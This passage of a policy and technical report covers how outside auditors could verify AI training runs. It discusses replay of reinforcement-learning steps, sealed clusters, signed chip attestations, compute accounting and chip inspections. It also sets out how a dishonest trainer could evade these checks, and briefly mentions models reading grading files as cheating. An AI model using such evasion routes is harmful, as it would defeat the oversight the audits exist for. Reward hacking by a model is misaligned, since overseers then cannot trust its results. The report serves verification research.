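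Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can together take more computation than pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, used more computation on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pre-training the base model. The article claims that this is now true of frontier companies generally, but Cursor is the only example it cites, and few companies publish how much computation they use for each stage. Each operation also costs more to repeat in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed there, which roughly doubles the price per operation compared with pre-training.

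### Checking text faster than the model wrote it

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to load the model's weights from memory again for every token, and it spends much of its time idle while they load. An auditor already has the finished text and can run all its tokens through the model at once, which takes about as many operations but much less time.

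*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check text from untrusted computers. Once every 32 tokens, the computer generating the text takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which are the least affected by rounding. It stores their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The checker recomputes the values in one parallel pass and accepts small differences.

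In the tests, the method raised no false alarms across different GPUs and caught every change of model, prompt or number format. For example, at most 28 of the 128 values had a different exponent in honest runs, compared with at least 67 when the prompt included a hidden instruction to praise tacos.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a real run in which the company Prime Intellect used TOPLOC. Volunteers' computers around the world generated the responses for a model with 32 billion weights, and the company's own cluster computed the updates. Generating the responses took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates. Recording the fingerprints slowed the volunteers' computers by about 1 percent, and the checkers usually finished within a minute because they tested only a random part of each submission.

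Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking text can be up to 100 times faster than writing it, while Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, give 3 to 5 times as typical. The advantage is probably smaller when the computer writing the text handles many requests at once, because it then wastes less time waiting for memory.

These checks protected the trainer from the volunteers. An auditor who distrusts the trainer can use them too, but faces two problems. First, TOPLOC has difficulty detecting slight updates to a fine-tuned model, and successive models in a reinforcement-learning run differ only slightly. Second, the fingerprints show only that the model processed a text, so a trainer could write the responses itself, run them through the model and submit valid fingerprints. INTELLECT-2's checkers looked for signs of this, such as too many tokens that the model gave a very low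 probability, but a careful forger could avoid those.

Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by using a seed to fix the random choices. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds random noise generated from the seed to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5 and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software picks the second token. An auditor with the same seed should get the same result. In their tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The rest were near ties, where rounding could change which token had the highest total, so a response of 10,000 tokens might contain up to 200 places where a dishonest trainer could have chosen between tokens. The seeds must also follow a rule set in advance so that the trainer cannot choose them.

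### Making generation repeatable

The remaining mismatches disappear if generation gives the same bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in 2025 why it usually doesn't. The lab sent one model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

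The answers differed mainly because the server handled varying numbers of requests together, which changed how the software split its sums. Fixing the order of addition made all 1,000 answers identical, but a speed test then took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to 34 percent.

Generation and training normally run on separate software, which can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Developers have reason to remove this difference anyway, because it can destabilize training. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* made these probabilities match bit for bit for a model with 1.7 billion weights, but the run took 2.4 times as long. By August 2026, *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) had reduced the added time to 25 percent for a model with 35 billion weights on eight H100s. Generation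 took 31 percent longer and the updates took 19 percent longer.

*IsoExec* also gives the same probabilities when several chips share a matrix multiplication, as does *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Neither result covers the gradients, which an auditor also has to reproduce. LMSYS made generation and gradients deterministic for a model with 8 billion weights, and two runs produced identical curves. At the time, its software did not support mixture-of-experts models or multiplications split among more than two chips.

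With such software, the auditor can require every token to match and still check the text in parallel. In Jiang's test, a step took about 26 minutes, including 13 for generation and 10 for the update. If the parallel pass is 3 to 5 times as fast as generation, checking the text and repeating the update would take 12 to 14 minutes.

### The record of one step

In each round of INTELLECT-2, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, and the trainer used these 4,096 responses for eight updates. To check such a round, an auditor would need the following records:

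| Record | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights that wrote each response | Replay the updates since the last checkpoint |
| Prompts | Repeat the selection from its seed |
| Sampling seeds | Recompute them from the agreed rule |
| All responses, including discarded ones | Run them through the model in parallel and compare the tokens |
| Rewards and the code that assigned them | Run the code again |
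| Responses from tools, such as a search engine or a program the model ran | Run the tool again, if it gives the same result |
| Which responses went into which update | Repeat the update with the same ones |

The discarded responses matter because trainers often keep only some responses. INTELLECT-2's trainer dropped a group when all 16 responses to a prompt earned the same reward, because every advantage was then zero, and collected other groups instead. An auditor who saw only the remaining groups could not tell whether the trainer had also dropped some for another reason.

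The text takes little space compared with the model's weights. At the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens each, 4,096 responses take about half a gigabyte, and the fingerprints add a gigabyte. One copy of the weights takes 62 gigabytes.

Some developers already keep much of this record for their own purposes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 training environments. The developers stored every tool result, reward and error, and searched them for signs of cheating, such as the model reading the files used to grade it.

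Statistical tests on the finished model are a poor substitute for rerunning the training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that prompts the original model already handled well leave only a weak trace, because the model has little left to learn from them.

### What nobody can repeat

A live website may change or disappear between the run and the audit. The auditor can feed the stored page back to the model and confirm that the model's next tokens follow from it, but that doesn't show that the website ever returned that page. The trainer could have invented it to steer the model towards an answer they wanted to reward. A simulated environment is easier to check because the auditor can restart it from a recorded seed, as in *Auditability Is Not One Property*.

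Human ratings raise the same problem. The same person may rate the same answer differently a month later, so a new rating cannot prove the old one false. The auditor needs evidence from outside the trainer's files, such as an archived copy of the page or a rating that the rater signed at the time.

The timing of a large run also can't be repeated. In INTELLECT-2, sending new weights to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, so their computers generated responses with weights two or more steps old. Volunteers with faster computers and connections delivered their responses first. A second run with the same seeds would have put different responses into each update and produced a different model, even with bitwise reproducible software. The auditor therefore has to accept the recorded order and check each update separately. This still catches a false update, but it doesn't catch a trainer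 who held back unwanted responses and recorded them as late.

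## Could a secret frontier training run be audited?

An auditor who replays training needs the data, weights and code, which frontier developers most want to keep secret. A competitor who obtained the weights would have the model, and could learn from the code how to train the next one. A state that trains models for its military has even stronger reasons for secrecy. To protect these secrets, the replay could take place at a neutral site or on the trainer's own machines. Alternatively, the chips could sign a record of what they ran, but none of these methods helps with a run that the trainer never discloses.

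### A sealed cluster that both sides trust

Shavit's neutral cluster would work as follows:

1. During training, the trainer gives the auditor only hashes of the transcript.
2. For the audit, the trainer loads the real data, code and checkpoints into the cluster, which has no connection to the outside world.
3. The cluster compares the files with the hashes, replays some segments and reports whether they passed.
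4. The auditor can then run other agreed programs there, for example to test the final weights.

The auditor receives the verdicts without seeing the files. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies the same idea to treaties, where the auditor also has secrets. A state may not want to reveal how it tests foreign models for dangerous abilities, because developers could then train their models to pass. The two states would therefore bring their secrets to a data centre that they build and guard together, and only the results would leave it.

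The cluster could be fairly small. If Llama 3.1 405B's run had 100,000 steps, replaying 300 of them from stored checkpoints would take about 13 days on 256 H100s. But the results from 256 chips would exactly match those from the original 16,384 only with software like OPEN-1B's. With ordinary software, the auditor would have to accept results that match only within a tolerance.

Both sides also have to trust the cluster's chips. A rigged chip could leak the weights to the auditor or falsely report that the trainer passed the audit. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

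*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes using hardware that only one side trusts. If the auditor supplies the machines, the trainer has to rely on the building to stop them from leaking its secrets. A hidden transmitter that could get 1,000 bits a second past the walls would need about 200 years to send Llama 3.1 405B's weights, but less than half a minute to send a one-page description of a new training method.

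### Replay on the trainer's own machines

The trainer already has the right chips, software and data, so inspectors could visit, pick some segments and watch the trainer replay them. The trainer would have to trust the inspectors not to copy anything. The inspectors would also have to trust machines that the trainer controls, and a rigged machine could skip the calculation and display the checkpoint from the record.

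Shavit suggests asking the trainer for something the record doesn't contain, such as the weights at several points within a segment. The trainer would compute these in its own data centre, and a small neutral cluster would check some of the answers. The trainer would do most of the computation, but the cluster could miss a false step among the answers it didn't check.

### Chips that sign what they ran

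A trusted execution environment can make replay unnecessary. The chip contains a secret key certified by its manufacturer. It hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If that software is an agreed training program that also hashes its data and the finished weights, the signed statement links the program, the data and the weights. Liu and Sharma's training log needs this kind of protection.

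*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an early demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the French start-up Mithril Security. AICert used a simpler device called a Trusted Platform Module, a security component in most servers. When the computer starts, the module records hashes of the firmware and the main system files. AICert then issues a certificate that ties these hashes to the training code, the data and the finished weights. Unlike a trusted execution environment, the module does not shield the computer's memory during training.

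AICert covered only fine-tuning, with public data and GPUs rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. No outsider had audited it or tested how well it resisted attack. Aguirre and Millet write that such a certificate could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also say the project did not address poisoned data. The certificate can show which file the trainer used, but someone still has to examine the file.

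Protected training has become much cheaper since then. Nvidia's recent GPUs can encrypt their traffic and sign statements about their state, so the training no longer has to run on a protected CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with and without protection. On eight B200 GPUs, protection added 10 to 13 percent to the cost of training in 16-bit arithmetic. All of this came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange, while the arithmetic ran at almost full speed. At the same percentage, protection would add $10 million to $13 million to the cost of a $100 million run.

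Protecting a frontier run might add more overhead. Llama 3.1 405B's 16,384 chips would fill 2,048 such servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also did not test the security, and both work for Confidential.ai. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 research workshop, describes current versions as typically unsuitable for large-scale training. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that on servers with the newer B300 GPUs, the host computer still manages the network that connects them, though the customer can check some of its settings.

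The auditor has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever keeps the keys. A company's customers might accept this, but a Chinese inspector has little reason to accept a signature that depends on Nvidia and Intel. The trainer also holds the chips and can take them apart. Shavit expects a determined state to defeat the protection this way, but he thinks most such attacks would leave physical damage that inspectors could find. Signed statements would therefore still need to be backed by inspections.

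### Runs that nobody declares

Even a perfect audit of one model would not reveal that the trainer was training a forbidden one elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared uses of computing from searching for undeclared ones. The search involves accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure that there are no hidden data centres.

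For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting. The operator lists every job that its chips ran, the auditor verifies a sample, and both work out whether the unexplained chip-hours could hold a forbidden run. How precise the accounts must be depends on the size of the cluster. At 40 percent utilization, the following amounts of computation could go unnoticed:

| Cluster | Total chip-hours | Hidden in an unexplained 5% | Hidden in an unexplained 10% |
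|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s for 68 days | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 200,000 H100s for 90 days | 432 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations | 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations |

A 10 percent gap in the smaller cluster is too small for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but even a 5 percent gap in the larger cluster is large enough for three such runs.

Power meters could provide an independent estimate of the total computing a data centre does. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the power it draws with the power its declared jobs should need. But a trainer could deliberately run its declared jobs inefficiently, or exaggerate how much computing they took, and use the difference for undeclared work. The auditor therefore also has to know how efficiently each job could have run.

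### Counting and inspecting chips

Hidden data centres are harder to rule out. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips instead of looking for buildings, because several small sites can train one model together. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and record each sale. They could then visit the declared sites, count the chips again and install cameras to make sure none leave.

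Shavit calculates how many chips an inspector would have to examine to find a hash from a forbidden run. Suppose the run uses a share q of the chips for T days, and each chip saves f hashes of its weights a day on average, at random moments. The chance that a chip from the run saved at least one hash is 1 − e^(−fT), so to catch the run with probability p, the inspector needs to examine

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

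chips during that period. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days at their maximum speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips and each saves a hash every ten days, examining 63 chips gives a 90 percent chance of catching the run. This assumes that the run goes on to use twice the legal limit, because hashes from before it passes the limit prove nothing.

For the whole world, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His assumption leaves room for growth because it equals 30 million H100s, twice the total that Epoch AI counted in January 2026.

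Better algorithms are a bigger problem for this estimate. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold in a year, training an equally capable model takes a sixth as many chips, and catching the run takes six times as many inspections. After one year, the agency would need about 1,400 inspectors. The scheme also depends on firmware that records the hashes, and many chips already in use lack the security features to enforce this recording.

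### Watching the network

An auditor can also limit what a cluster can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but they would struggle to train a large model together.

If each group can send 10 megabytes a second, sending the gradient of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take 28 hours. Sending one at every step of a 100,000-step run would take more than 300 years. Some training methods need much less communication because they exchange compressed updates only once every many steps, but nobody has shown how well those methods work for a frontier model spread over thousands of groups.

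Reinforcement learning is another way around the limit. In a run like INTELLECT-2, a cluster restricted to generating text could do about four fifths of the work while a hidden cluster updated the weights. Sending one copy of INTELLECT-2's weights back to the first cluster at 10 megabytes a second would take less than two hours, so the auditor has to limit incoming data as well.

### How soon could this work?

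Scher and Thiergart say inspectors and cameras could start at once if governments let them in. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff also need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues caution that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Most of the technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues estimate that new features inside the chips would take several years to spread, while devices on the network might need only months of focused work.

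Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect that states could get round the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, and lists the amount of computing and the origin of training data among the things auditors can verify now or soon. This seems too optimistic about the origin of data, which even a perfect replay cannot establish.

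### What engineers had built by late 2026

The British engineering firm Amodo Design is building a pilot system that records network traffic and recomputes part of the work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) explains that the system uses DiFR, the seed-based method for checking generated text. The system therefore tests whether a known model produced certain answers, which is easier than checking how the model was trained.

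The network part relies on taps, devices that copy the signal on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps hash the traffic, and the auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proof protocol needs similar devices inside the cluster.

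In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with a 32-core processor kept up with a link of 400 gigabits a second when packets contained at least 1,500 bytes, but fell behind when they contained 512 bytes or less. Every link would need such a server, and data centres are starting to install links four times as fast. To answer the auditor's questions later, the trainer would also have to be able to recreate the traffic or store it, which for a full 400-gigabit link means about 4.3 petabytes a day.

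Few people have tried to break these systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install monitoring equipment on 16 H100s and let an independent team attack it. The company promises to publish the failures but says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It also reports that Amodo's review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers as "not on track" and finds that attack tests of recomputation have not begun.

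Much of the discussion at the AViD workshop, attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers, was about proving which model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computation used, as a direction for future research.

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. To verify compliance, Plan A combines slow network connections, taps, replay and regular wiping of the chips' memory, which keeps a half-trained model from building up there. One open question is how to recognize training. A replay can confirm that a particular program produced the recorded output, but someone still has to decide whether that program was answering questions or updating a model, and a dishonest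 operator could disguise the code.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer counts the operations and notifies the European Commission. Aguirre and Millet complained in 2024 that the Act's documentation duties depend on trusting the developer, and the Commission's newer powers only partly change this. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But testing a finished model does not reveal how much computation went into it. Even if the Commission had the weights and counted them, it would also need the number of training tokens to estimate the computation, and the weights don't reveal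 that number.

In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. Neither the reported terms of the accord nor the reported powers of the Commission mention replaying any training.

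### Does more assurance expose too many secrets?

The history of arms control suggests that an audit of a secret training run could be hard to agree on. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence, argues that AI worsens this conflict between verification and secrecy, because each improvement in monitoring can reveal more about the state that accepts it.

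Records of when chips are busy, for example, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its machines are and how quickly a state could mobilize its computing power in a crisis. A rival could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI. The article adds that a state which expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to accept monitoring, however well the monitoring protects secrets.

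This objection applies more to the search for undeclared runs than to replay. A sealed cluster can return only "pass" or "fail" for each segment, which reveals very little if the seal holds. Compute accounting needs continuous information about whole data centres, including those that do secret work for the government. A treaty could reduce this exposure by limiting reports to totals or delaying them, but either change would make violations harder to catch in time.

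People who want to start building the tools immediately agree that technology cannot create the political will for a treaty. But they argue that if governments wait for a crisis, they will have inspectors and cameras but few of the methods that protect secrets, and may have to choose between an intrusive agreement and none. Amodo Design reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

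Some of the preparation is cheap. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts now and practise inspections with outside groups. A company that also keeps its checkpoints could let an auditor check the run years later, once a trusted cluster exists.
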